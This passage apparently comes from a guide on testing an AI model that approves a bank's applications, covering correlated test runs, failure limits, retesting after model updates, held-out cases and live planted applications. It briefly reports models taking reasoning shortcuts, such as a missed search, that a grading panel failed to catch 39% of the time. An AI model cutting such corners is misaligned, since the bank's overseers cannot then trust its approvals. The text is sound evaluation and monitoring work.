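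The word "independent" matters too. If the bank runs Pellgate Joinery 300 times, it learns a lot about Pellgate and little about other companies. Ten runs on each of 30 companies are better but still aren't worth 300 separate cases. If $m$ is the number of runs per company and $\rho$ measures how far runs on one company tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of runs is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

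With $\rho=0.5$, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs and support a limit no lower than 5.5%. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate $\rho$, so the cautious choice is to count companies instead of runs. The 30 companies support a limit of about 10%.

The formula also holds only if the bank notices every failure. The bank can reasonably assume this when a program checks for a missing search, but not when another model grades the reasoning. Ren and colleagues' panel missed 39% of shortcuts. With a grader that missed the same share of failures, 300 runs without a reported failure would support a limit of about 1.6%, because only 61% of failures would be reported.

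Whether 1% is good enough depends on the branch. Suppose the bank gets 10,000 applications a year, 20 of them with a listed owner. A 1% failure rate would mean one wrong approval every five years among those with a listed owner, and about a hundred mistakes a year among the rest. The bank may still worry more about the one wrong approval and want a limit of 0.1% for that branch. For exact matches, it would be easier to have the gate block the approval than to run 3,000 tests. The gate can't do this for near matches, so they should get the largest share of the testing.

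### Retesting after an update

These results apply only to the tested combination of model version, prompt, tools and thresholds. If any of these changes, the $3/n$ limit no longer applies, because the old clean runs came from a different system. A developer may replace a hosted model on its own schedule, so the bank should keep its test cases ready and run the old and new versions side by side while both are available. Staff can then read every case in which the verdict or the steps changed.

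The bank can reuse the same cases to look for damage, but once it has adjusted the system to pass them, they cannot support a new limit. Suppose the model approves two planted matches, and the bank rewrites the prompt until the model declines both. Rerunning the same 300 cases shows only that the repair works on known examples. To support the 1% limit again, the bank needs 300 new cases, so it should keep a reserve that the prompt writers never see.

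Some changes may come without notice, such as a new field in a search tool's reply. The bank can watch for these by sending ten planted applications a day through the live system, with a block to stop them from opening real accounts. If a change raised the failure rate on such cases to 5%, the bank would have a 40% chance of seeing at least one failure on the first day and a 97% chance within a week, after 70 cases.
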